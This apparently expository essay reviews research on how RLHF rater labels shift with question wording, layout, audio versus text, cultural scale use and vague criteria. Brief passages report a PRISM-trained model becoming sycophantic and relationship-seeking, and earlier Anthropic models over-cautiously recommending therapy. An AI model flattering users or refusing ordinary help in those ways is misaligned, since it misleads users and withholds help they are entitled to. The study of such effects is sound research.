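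Explicit training had a stronger effect. In a separate experiment, raters who had learned to calculate partial return followed it 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for an untrained group. But when the researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule, they averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while raters who had learned regret averaged 6.3. A developer can evidently train people to label by a rule they agree with only some of the time.

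A follow-up showed that the effect of a new wording is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. This let them distinguish regret from the change in expected return, a rule that also gives credit for luck. To get answers that followed this second rule, they asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They asked ten others the question about decision-making and another ten the neutral question.

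Neither special question moved the labels significantly towards its intended rule. But "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did move them significantly towards regret, which the other question, about decision-making, was meant to do. With the decision-making question, the share of labels that matched regret fell from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent, the opposite of what the researchers wanted, though this could be chance. For the original experiment, the researchers had drawn up several candidate questions and voted on which would work best. As with the clarified versions of the Gödel question, experts were poor at predicting how people would interpret the wording.

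Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether the question affected what an AI system learned. They estimated the game's points from different subsets of the labels, worked out the best way to drive under each estimate, and checked how well this did in the real game. In the original experiment, both special questions led to near-perfect driving more often than the neutral one when the learning method assumed the matching rule. The improvement for regret is puzzling, because the labels had barely changed. The researchers judged these results from graphs, without a significance test, so the improvements may not be reliable. In the follow-up, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" again helped when the method assumed its intended rule, but the results for decision-making were mixed.

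These are preference comparisons, as in RLHF, but most preference data for chatbots concern single replies, for which partial return and regret are usually equivalent. Raters may still have to choose between judging a decision and judging its result, as they would if the sister had misread the accounts.

### The layout of the screen

Raters' answers can also change when the wording stays the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), using a task in which raters put each item into a category instead of choosing between two items. They asked 917 people in the United States whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All the raters read the same definitions and examples. Three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets in each of five layouts.

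| Layout | Offensive language (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Each tweet: offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0 | 31.8 |

The lowest and highest figures for hate speech differ by 6.7 percentage points, or about 200 of the 3,000 tweets. Raters applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Perhaps some raters ticked one box and moved on, which they could not do when each label had its own screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use the single screen, because it takes fewer clicks.

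Order mattered most when raters went through all their tweets twice. They found less offensive language when they looked for it on the second pass, possibly because they were tired by then. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, raters labelled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second.

No layout is obviously correct, because people disagree about what counts as hate speech. If raters using one layout label more items as hate speech, they could be paying more attention, or they could be quicker to condemn.

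Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, a language model that researchers often use to classify text, on the labels from each layout. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on tweets with a given label and its accuracy on tweets without it. On a test set that combined labels from all five layouts, the models trained on single-screen labels did worst at recognising offensive language, scoring 77.2 per cent, while the others scored between 79.2 and 80.2 per cent. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1 to 70.4 per cent. The models also disagreed about some tweets, and those trained on labels from the last layout in the table needed more data to become reasonably good at detecting hate speech.

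Models did not predict labels better when they were trained and tested on the same layout, as they should have if each layout had given raters a different idea of hate speech. This suggests that the layouts affected how careful raters were, or how readily they ticked a box, more than what they understood hate speech to be. If so, the layout effect differs from the two readings of a path in the grid world, where a rater could apply either rule with equal care.

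A rater who becomes quicker to say yes will label more text as hate speech. Preference data will not necessarily shift by the same amount, because a rater can judge two replies more strictly and still prefer the same one.

### AI raters and task design

AI models used in place of human raters don't tire, but they too are sensitive to the layout of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models. They kept the definitions and basic instructions constant and varied three features of the task: whether a model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence. With two possible orders for the joint judgement, this made 12 designs, and they ran each one three times.

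When Reiter and colleagues repeated a design, the models' labels hardly changed. Median agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Between designs, it fell to 0.76. A developer who tested a model only by rerunning the same prompt would therefore overestimate how dependable its labels are.

The share of tweets that the models labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent. Much of this variation came from the choice of model, as GPT-4o-mini averaged 39.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6. Task design alone also had a larger effect on models than on people. The standard deviation of the hate-speech figures across designs was 5.1 percentage points for the models and 2.7 for the people in Kern and colleagues' data. For offensive language, the figures were 4.6 and 3.3. The comparison is approximate because the people and models did not use exactly the same designs.

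Layout also affected the models differently from people. When asked for both labels together, people labelled language as offensive less often, by 6 percentage points, but the models did so more often, by about 2.7 points. Showing six tweets at once led three models to label more hate speech and four to label less. A developer therefore can't assume that a layout will affect an AI rater as it affected people, or that it will affect two AI raters in the same way.

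Asking for a confidence score does not solve the problem, because doing so raised the offensive-language figure by 2.3 points. The scores were also better at predicting whether a model would repeat its own label than whether people would agree with it.

These results are also about classification. The seven models came from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, so Claude and Gemini might behave differently. The experiment did not test the effect of changing the wording.

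### Reading and listening

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) found evidence in *Same Words, Different Judgments* that presentation affects preference comparisons. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two AI replies, and converted the replies to audio with speech software. Of the 94 raters, some read the replies and others listened to them. Everyone read the conversation so far, rated both replies on a 100-point slider with hidden numbers, and then chose the better one or declared a tie.

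For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues checked whether readers and listeners gave the same reply the higher average rating. The two groups agreed on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what you would expect by chance. Still, scores for individual replies were fairly consistent within each group when averaged over about nine raters (0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, where 1 is perfect).

Many of the replies must have been close in quality, and two separate groups of readers would also disagree about some close pairs. Readers and listeners agreed more often when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner, so the 53 per cent figure exaggerates how often the medium reverses a strong preference. But the medium did matter. The difference in ratings between the two replies changed from text to audio, and the change varied with the prompt, so no single correction would turn one set of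 labels into the other.

Longer replies got higher ratings in both groups, but length affected listeners' ratings less. Listeners also chose between replies on smaller differences in rating, 28 points on average compared with 42 for readers. Both groups rated whichever reply came second about 2.6 points higher. A developer can cancel out that advantage by showing each reply first half of the time, but this won't make text labels suitable for a voice assistant.

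### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

Raters may also change their answers depending on how they think those answers will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, some from an AI and some from other people.

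In one experiment, researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this every round. Another 103 people played without any mention of training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less). They treated fair offers no differently, and it made no difference whether the offer came from a person or an AI.

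In a second experiment, participants behaved the same way when they knew that only others would face the AI, which suggests they weren't just trying to make it more generous to themselves. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5 per cent of the winnings from one randomly chosen round. The results therefore don't show that people would give up a substantial sum to teach an AI to be fair.

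The effect can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people again rejected unfair offers in order to teach an AI fairness. When those who had trained the AI came back and learned that their choices would no longer train anything, they kept playing the same way, and the researchers conclude that this had become a habit.

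In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers that people would make later. Participants would have earned the most by accepting low offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers. They rejected unfair offers instead, which the researchers take as a sign that people rely on intuition when training an AI.

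Participants in these experiments accepted or rejected money instead of doing a classification task or comparing AI replies, so the results can't show how often the same thing happens in RLHF. But paid raters usually know that they are training an AI. A rater who would enjoy a blunt, funny reply might still choose the polite one because they think a chatbot should be polite. Raters who are asked "Which response do you prefer?" have to decide for themselves whether to answer as a user or as a teacher.

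## What raters supply when criteria and prompts are incomplete

Asking raters which response is more helpful or less harmful is less vague than asking which one they prefer, but raters still have to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Even with a precise definition of helpfulness, raters may still have to guess what the user wanted if the user's message doesn't make it clear.

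### "Helpful" and "harmless"

Anthropic left "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" largely undefined when it collected HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of preference labels. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, quote the company's explanation that crowdworkers mostly used their own intuitions about both. Anthropic hoped that varied data from many people would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. OpenAI, by contrast, chose its raters partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers.

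These approaches give raters different jobs. Coyne (2026) describes three in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*: raters may be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, or deciding on the public's behalf how the system should behave. The question "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first job. Asking whether most people would find a reply offensive suggests the second, and asking whether the system should be able to produce it suggests the third. But a rater told only to "evaluate whether this output is offensive" could be doing any of them. A rater who enjoys a crude joke but expects most people to dislike it could honestly answer yes or no.

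The raters' job also affects what a disagreement means. If two raters are standing in for the designers and disagree, at least one has misjudged what the designers want, but there is no reason to expect agreement between raters who represent the public.

Developers can define a criterion more precisely. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) has raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 based on quality, clarity and completeness, while ignoring safety and morality. A thorough answer to a dangerous question should therefore score highly. Raters no longer have to decide whether safety counts towards helpfulness, but they still have to judge what the user needed and how much detail was enough.

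Separate criteria also don't settle how to balance them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on its HH-RLHF work, reports that many earlier models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had put too much weight on harmlessness, and partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. So the balance depended on the developers' mix of data as well as on raters' judgements of particular replies.

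### Measuring the discretion left to raters

Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who must apply general principles to cases those principles don't settle. To measure how much discretion raters have, they took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered rules for chatbots from users. For each pair of replies, they had GPT-4o judge which reply, if either, fitted each principle better.

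They call a case a consensus if at least one principle favours one reply and none favours the other. If two principles favour different replies, the case is a conflict. For instance, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor", but only the second refers the user to an expert. If no principle favours either reply, they call the case indifference.

The researchers applied this method to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset, and found conflicts between principles in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In these cases a rater has to choose which principle matters more, and over many labels the choices reveal an order of priority. Buyl and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the principles' win rates into a weight for each principle. For example, if two principles favour different replies in 100 pairs and raters side with the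 first principle in 70, its weight is about 0.85 higher than the second's.

In HH-RLHF, the principles with the highest weights were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed every time. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as you would expect in data about avoiding harm.

In HH-RLHF, raters also went against the consensus in 28.9 per cent of the cases where there was one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so 14.4 per cent of the time when judging which reply was better overall, 20.0 per cent when judging helpfulness and 14.0 per cent when judging safety. "Arbitrary", Buyl and colleagues' term for these choices, is too strong, because the list of principles came from a different project and was not the standard that raters had been applying. A single principle is also enough to make a consensus, so if GPT-4o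 thought that only "be helpful" distinguished two replies, a rater's choice of the less helpful one because it seemed safer would count as arbitrary.

The 28.9 per cent also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a reply rejects cruelty itself takes discretion. GPT-4o went against the consensus in less than 1 per cent of cases, but that consensus was made up of its own judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against it in 7 to 16 per cent of cases. The figures for raters therefore measure how often people disagreed with GPT-4o, not how often they chose without a reason.

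A longer list of principles would not remove the discretion. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would leave fewer cases without guidance but create more conflicts, while making principles more specific would reduce conflicts but leave more cases without guidance. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a general explanation from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. A principle can be clear and still leave open which features of a case matter, or how to weigh it against other principles. "Be helpful" doesn't settle whether the user who asked about their sister and her boss wanted a verdict or advice. Someone has to decide. Razeghi notes that this can happen in the instructions to raters, in a tie-breaking rule or when developers combine the labels, and the final label doesn't show where it happened.

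Outsiders could check some of these decisions if developers published enough about them. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards (documents released with a model) and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how RLHF projects select and instruct raters. They concluded that developers disclose too little for anyone to assess properly how well the finished systems reflect different people's values. They also found that RLHF falls short of the standards of survey research, for example in defining the population that raters are supposed to represent. Without the raters' instructions, outsiders can't tell whether a "harmful" label reflects the rater's own idea of harm or the company's.

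### What people say they want and what they reward

Developers who leave a criterion open could still ask raters what they look for in a reply. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the PRISM dataset to test how well this works. Before talking to any models, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. Participants then scored 29,347 replies from 1 to 100.

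Chen and colleagues compared replies to the same message and estimated how each feature of the text related to the score, holding the others constant. These are some of the results:

| Feature of the reply | Quality it was meant to measure | Change in score per standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
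| Freedom from defects such as repetition | Good writing | +1.6 |
| Cautions and caveats | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI | None | −2.1 |

Reply length had the strongest association with scores, although the survey included no question about it. Participants' priorities also did little to predict which measured features they rewarded. For example, participants who cared especially about creativity did not reliably give higher scores to replies with a more varied vocabulary.

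Participants tended to see longer replies as more factual and informative, so they may have used length as a sign of something they did value. The result therefore doesn't show that people are wrong about what they want. The text measures were also crude. People did not see replies with more caveats as safer, so the near-zero result for caveats is weak evidence about whether people reward safety. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, priorities did predict scores. People who cared more about creativity gave higher scores to models that others found creative.

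Specific requests were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A developer who wants to know whether raters are rewarding length should ask about it directly or measure it, rather than rely on a general question about what matters to raters.

Models trained on such ratings can pick up qualities that nobody listed. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the pooled PRISM ratings. It became wordier, more sycophantic (prone to flatter and agree) and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. When 530 of the original participants returned two years later, they preferred it to the model without this training.

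### Prompts with two reasonable readings

Even raters with identical criteria can disagree if the user's message is incomplete. *Diverging Preferences* investigated why raters disagreed in two datasets made up mostly of requests from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the helpfulness of each reply in about 12,000 pairs. The researchers selected pairs on which raters had preferred different replies, excluding those where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2.

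They drew up a list of causes by reading 100 disagreements from each dataset. These are the percentages of disagreements in which they found each cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20 | 22 |
| Verbosity | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal over safety | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal over what the model can do | 4 | 4 |
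| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Two different refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in a reply | 14 | 24 |

Each column adds up to about 160 per cent because a disagreement can have several causes.

One of the underspecified prompts in HelpSteer2 was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that returns data when people type commands, usually after a marker such as "postgres=#". The first reply treated the prompt as a request to play a character. It began "I am a PostgreSQL server" and described the server as robust and scalable. The second reply included an agreement to pretend, the marker "postgres=#" and the question "Now what?"

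A rater who thinks the user wanted a character will probably prefer the first reply, since the second contains very little, while a rater who thinks the user wanted to practise database commands will prefer the second, because a real server doesn't output descriptions of its own strengths. Like Ruth and Daniel, they may have the same values. One more sentence from the user, such as "I'll type commands and you show me the output", would settle their disagreement, but a stricter definition of helpfulness would not.

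Raters also differ in what they know. Someone who has never used a database might take "postgres=#" for a glitch and choose the first reply without noticing the other reading. An experienced programmer who recognised the marker but thought the user wanted a character would give the same label.

Verbosity was a more common cause of disagreement than underspecification in both datasets. In MultiPref, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply discussed what to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. The researchers class such disagreements as matters of taste, but some may also come from missing information. A rater who pictures someone at a shop counter will probably want the short reply, while one who pictures someone planning an anniversary may want the long one. The same applies to technical complexity,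 where raters have to guess how much the user already knows.

Underspecification contributed to disagreement on roughly 8 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref (20 per cent of the 39 per cent with a disagreement) and roughly 5 per cent in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts must be more common than that, because the method misses them when all the raters happen to choose the same reading or both replies are based on the same one.

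These estimates rest on small samples and on the researchers' own reading of the replies. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 further disagreements from each dataset to check their categories. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The codes identify differences between the replies that could explain a disagreement, but a rater who chose the first PostgreSQL reply may have just liked its style.

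### Whether there was a preference to record

When raters disagree, some of them may have had no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people's answers to the same political question change almost at random when they are asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference labels also contain such "non-attitudes".

Their best-known example comes from PRISM. A participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A single opinion about greetings is unlikely to justify all three scores.

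Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. When a model gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one participant scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and perhaps a different thought came first each time. A constructed preference therefore reflects some of what a person cares about, even though it may not last.

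The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical reply to an identical message more than once, with scores that differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 mistakes such as not reading the reply, and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers left out cases where the scores were closer together. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They classified all 18 cases that involved greetings, thanks or similar phrases as non-attitudes, as you would expect if they thought nobody could have real preferences about such phrases.

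Even the greeting's scores may have differed because raters saw it beside different replies. As Kirk and colleagues describe, PRISM participants opened each conversation with a message and saw up to four replies from different models. They scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the numbers hidden. Someone who used the slider to compare replies could put "Hi there!" near the bottom beside a warmer greeting and near the top beside a garbled one. Ghafouri and colleagues kept the message, reply and model the same, but the other replies on the screen could still have differed.

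The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs. This is surprising, because the scores differed by 15 points or more in only 136 of the 683 pairs (20 per cent) in the main count. The higher figure may come from a wider count of 43,933 pairs, 55 per cent of which differed by that much. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations with up to four opening replies each, so it has at most about 48,000 pairs of replies to the same message. The wider count therefore probably consists largely of such pairs, and scoring different replies differently is not inconsistent.

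### Equivalent prompts and inconsistent raters

For a second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and compared each person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair. In 47 of 281 comparisons, or 16.7 per cent, the ratings were more than 30 points apart.

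| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Gaps of more than 30 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2 |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0 |

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and it is doubtful that the two reactor prompts are. One is a question about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Both are dangerous, but a reader could take the first for sabotage and the second for a reckless attempt to generate more electricity. On average, participants rated the first prompt 15 points higher, so many of them evidently saw a difference. Without this pair, the share of large gaps falls to 25 of 190, or 13 per cent.

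The app prompts are better evidence because many individuals rated them very differently, even though their average ratings are almost the same. Some of these gaps would probably have appeared even with identical wording, but nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't show how many.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. They report that removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But here they measured inconsistency in a different way, by sorting the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculating this ratio for each rater and theme:

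inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the prompts were chosen at random

The ratio is low if a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But some of those prompts can be much more harmful than others. One of the self-harm prompts asks which household items people misuse, so that the user can avoid the risks, and another asks much the same without giving that reason. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 is perfectly consistent by this measure. A more careful rater who gives the first prompt a lower score will seem less consistent, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that a protective purpose should make a prompt less harmful.

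This may help explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. People who treat a whole theme as dangerous tend to give everything in it a high score. Removing the less consistent half would make the labels stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

The changed verdicts came from simulations in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. With so few raters, verdicts on borderline prompts would sometimes change even between two random draws from the same group. The researchers would have to compare these counts with the number of changes produced by chance to find out how many were due to inconsistency.

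### Consistent answers to a different question

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that even a perfect measure of consistency could not show that raters had answered the intended question. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will label a repeated item the same way, and the label will reflect a real preference. But if the developer meant "emotionally supportive", that preference is about something else. If raters disagree because of their values, it may make sense to train models for different users, but if they disagree because they define the word differently, the developer should change the question.

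The same is true of prompts. A rater who always takes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" as a request to play a character will choose the first reply every time, while one who sees both readings may choose the first reply one day and the second the next. A developer who keeps only consistent raters would therefore drop the rater who noticed the ambiguity.

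## Why raters in different countries label AI responses differently

Raters in different countries can give different labels because their values differ or because they read the task differently. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), raters in Brazil gave English social media comments an average offensiveness score above 1.2 on a five-point scale starting at 0, while the average from raters in China was below 0.6.

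Raters in Brazil may object more to insults than raters in China do, which would be a difference in values. Or the two groups may have read the question differently, if some raters judged whether a comment offended them and others whether it might offend anyone. English is a foreign language for most people in both countries, and an insult may not feel the same in a foreign language. Brazilian raters may also choose high numbers more readily whatever they are rating, which would be a response style. The raters may not have been typical of their countries, either. More than two-thirds of those in China were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half in every other country.

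A developer who wants an AI system to respect Brazilian values has to know which of these caused the gap. If the cause wasn't a difference in values, the remedy is a clearer question, a translation, a different answer format or a better sample.

### Same opinions, different averages

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group that answers it. People who hold the same opinion must then have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their country:

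P(answer | opinion, country) = P(answer | opinion)

Suppose 100 people in each of three countries rate a chatbot's reply from 1 to 7. In every country, 70 think the reply is good and 30 think it is bad, and they hold these opinions equally strongly. People in Country A favour the ends of the scale. People in Countries B and C stay near the middle, but those in Country C add a point because they don't like to criticise.

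| | Rating from the 70 who think it good | Rating from the 30 who think it bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 7 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Country B | 5 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Country C | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |

Raters in Country B give the reply the lowest average score. If the developer counts only a 6 or 7 as approval, 70 per cent of raters in Countries A and C approve of the reply, and none in Country B do.

Subtracting a fixed amount from Country A's ratings would not solve the problem. If only 30 people in each country liked the reply, Country A would average 2.8 and Country B 3.6, so the same habit of choosing extremes would make Country A look more critical instead of less.

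All the ratings in the example follow one formula:

rating = a + b × opinion

Here the opinion is +1 for good and −1 for bad. Country A has a = 4 and b = 3, Country B has a = 4 and b = 1, and Country C has a = 5 and b = 1. A habit of agreeing raises a, and a habit of choosing extremes raises b.

Most differences in scale use disappear when raters choose between two replies. The difference between a rater's two scores is b × (opinion of the first reply − opinion of the second), so a cancels out and b doesn't change which reply the rater prefers. A rater who would score the replies 7 and 1 makes the same choice as one who would score them 5 and 3. Scale use matters again if raters also have to say how strongly they prefer a reply, as on Anthropic's 8-point scale. Pairwise choices can also hide disagreement. If raters in one country find both replies offensive and raters in another find both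 harmless, their choices may be identical.

Asking raters to choose between replies does not help when two groups interpret the scenario differently. If most raters in one country agreed with Ruth about who had made the mistake and most in another agreed with Daniel, the labels would differ by country even if everyone had the same values.

A word in the probe question can also lead raters in different countries to label responses differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes an international consultation in which people broadly agreed that AI in education should be "accessible". Participants in Nigeria took this to be about the quality of the output, while those in Japan and Germany took it to be about adapting to the individual. If a developer asked them which of two replies from an AI tutor was more accessible, people who want the same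 things from a tutor could give different answers.

### How people use rating scales

People in different countries use rating scales differently. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, 5,162 high-school students answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. Students in Sendai and Taipei chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States. The American students chose the extremes more often than any other group.

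The habit of agreeing also varies between countries. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey questions about family and gender roles in Europe, cites research that found it to be more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. It is also more common among older people and people with less education.

Most of the variation in extreme responding (choosing the ends of a rating scale) and in the tendency to agree is between people with similar backgrounds. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* compared 523 Western, South Asian, East Asian and South-East Asian participants. Cultural group explained 9 per cent of the variation in extreme responding and 11 per cent of the variation in agreeing. Klar, Christopher Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Personality, culture and extreme response style*, tried to predict extreme responding from both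 culture and personality, and adding personality improved their models most.

*Extreme Response Style* (Batchelor and Miao, 2016) pooled earlier studies and related extreme responding, the tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale, to age, gender, education, race, intelligence and the number of points on the scale. Two countries can therefore appear to have different response styles only because a recruiter found graduates in one and school-leavers in the other.

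Researchers disagree about why people from different cultures use rating scales differently. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports growing support for linking extreme, agreeing and middle responding to collectivism, which puts the group before the individual. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites a study in which people from more collectivist settings gave more extreme answers. But in the high-school study, the students who chose the extremes were in the United States, which is usually considered individualist. Developers therefore can't use a country's reputation as collectivist or individualist to predict how its people will use a scale.

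Statistical corrections can also erase real differences between countries. The authenticity researchers subtracted each cultural group's average across all questions and divided by its standard deviation. In the example of the three countries, this kind of correction could make the ratings match even if people in one country really did like every reply more.

People also tend to judge themselves against the people around them, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. Someone who is always five minutes late may call herself unpunctual in a country where everyone is on time, but punctual in one where people are often late. If everyone judges this way, countries with very different habits can have similar average self-ratings. *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* deals with rankings that can be distorted by both this effect and differences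 in scale use.

A rater with blunt colleagues may score a curt reply as polite. Asking raters which of two replies is more polite mostly removes this effect, because each rater applies the same standard to both. If asked which reply is better, raters may still choose the one that sounds more like the people they know.

### Judging in a foreign language

Many datasets that compare countries use only English, so some raters work in their first language and others in a foreign one. To test whether this affects moral judgement, psychologists have given bilingual people the same dilemma in either their first language or a foreign one. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that people using a foreign language were more willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five people, but no more willing to divert a trolley to save five.

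Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 97 results from 9,672 people. Using a foreign language made answers more utilitarian by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The effect depended on the kind of story:

| Kind of story | Effect of a foreign language (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge | 0.32 |
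| Impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch | 0.11 |
| Everyday moral judgements | 0.12 |

Only the effect for personal dilemmas was clearly different from zero. If 30 per cent of people would push the man when reading in their own language, an effect of 0.32 would raise this to about 43 per cent in a foreign one. Labelling most AI responses is closer to making everyday judgements, where language seems to matter little.

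The size of the language effect also depended on the answer format. For impersonal dilemmas, it was 0.27 when people answered on a scale with several points and 0.05 when they had only two options. A rating scale may therefore detect a language effect that a two-option question would miss.

If people respond differently in a foreign language because they misunderstand the scenario, the difference should shrink as they become more fluent, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found fewer utilitarian choices among more proficient speakers, and suggests the reason is stronger emotional attachment to the language rather than better understanding of the story. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and Russo, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference, but that the similarity between the two languages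 did. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman and Barttfeld), a review of 57 studies, concluded that proficiency rarely changes the responses.

*Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* offers another explanation, which is that thinking in a foreign language takes more effort and leaves people with fewer ways to express themselves. If so, a rater could understand every word of a scenario and still judge it differently than they would in their first language.

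Translating the task would let everyone work in their first language, but then the wording would differ between countries, as it did in the Japanese version of the Gödel question.

### How much country explains

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate safety datasets and found only eight that record both where raters come from and basic facts such as their age and gender. The researchers used the World Values Survey to group countries into cultural zones, then estimated how much of the variation between raters each kind of information explained, allowing for some items being worse than others.

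These are the results for three of the datasets and the average for all eight:

| Dataset | Explained by cultural zone (%) | Explained by age, gender and other demographics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| D3CODE | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| PRISM | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Average of eight | 5.1 | 5.2 |

On average, cultural zone accounted for 5.1 per cent of the variation between raters. This may be an overestimate, because the average includes 18.4 per cent for CulturalFrames, a dataset of AI-generated images. Raters from each culture judged a different set of these images, so some of that variation may come from the images themselves. Without CulturalFrames, the average is about 3 per cent.

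### DICES and D3CODE
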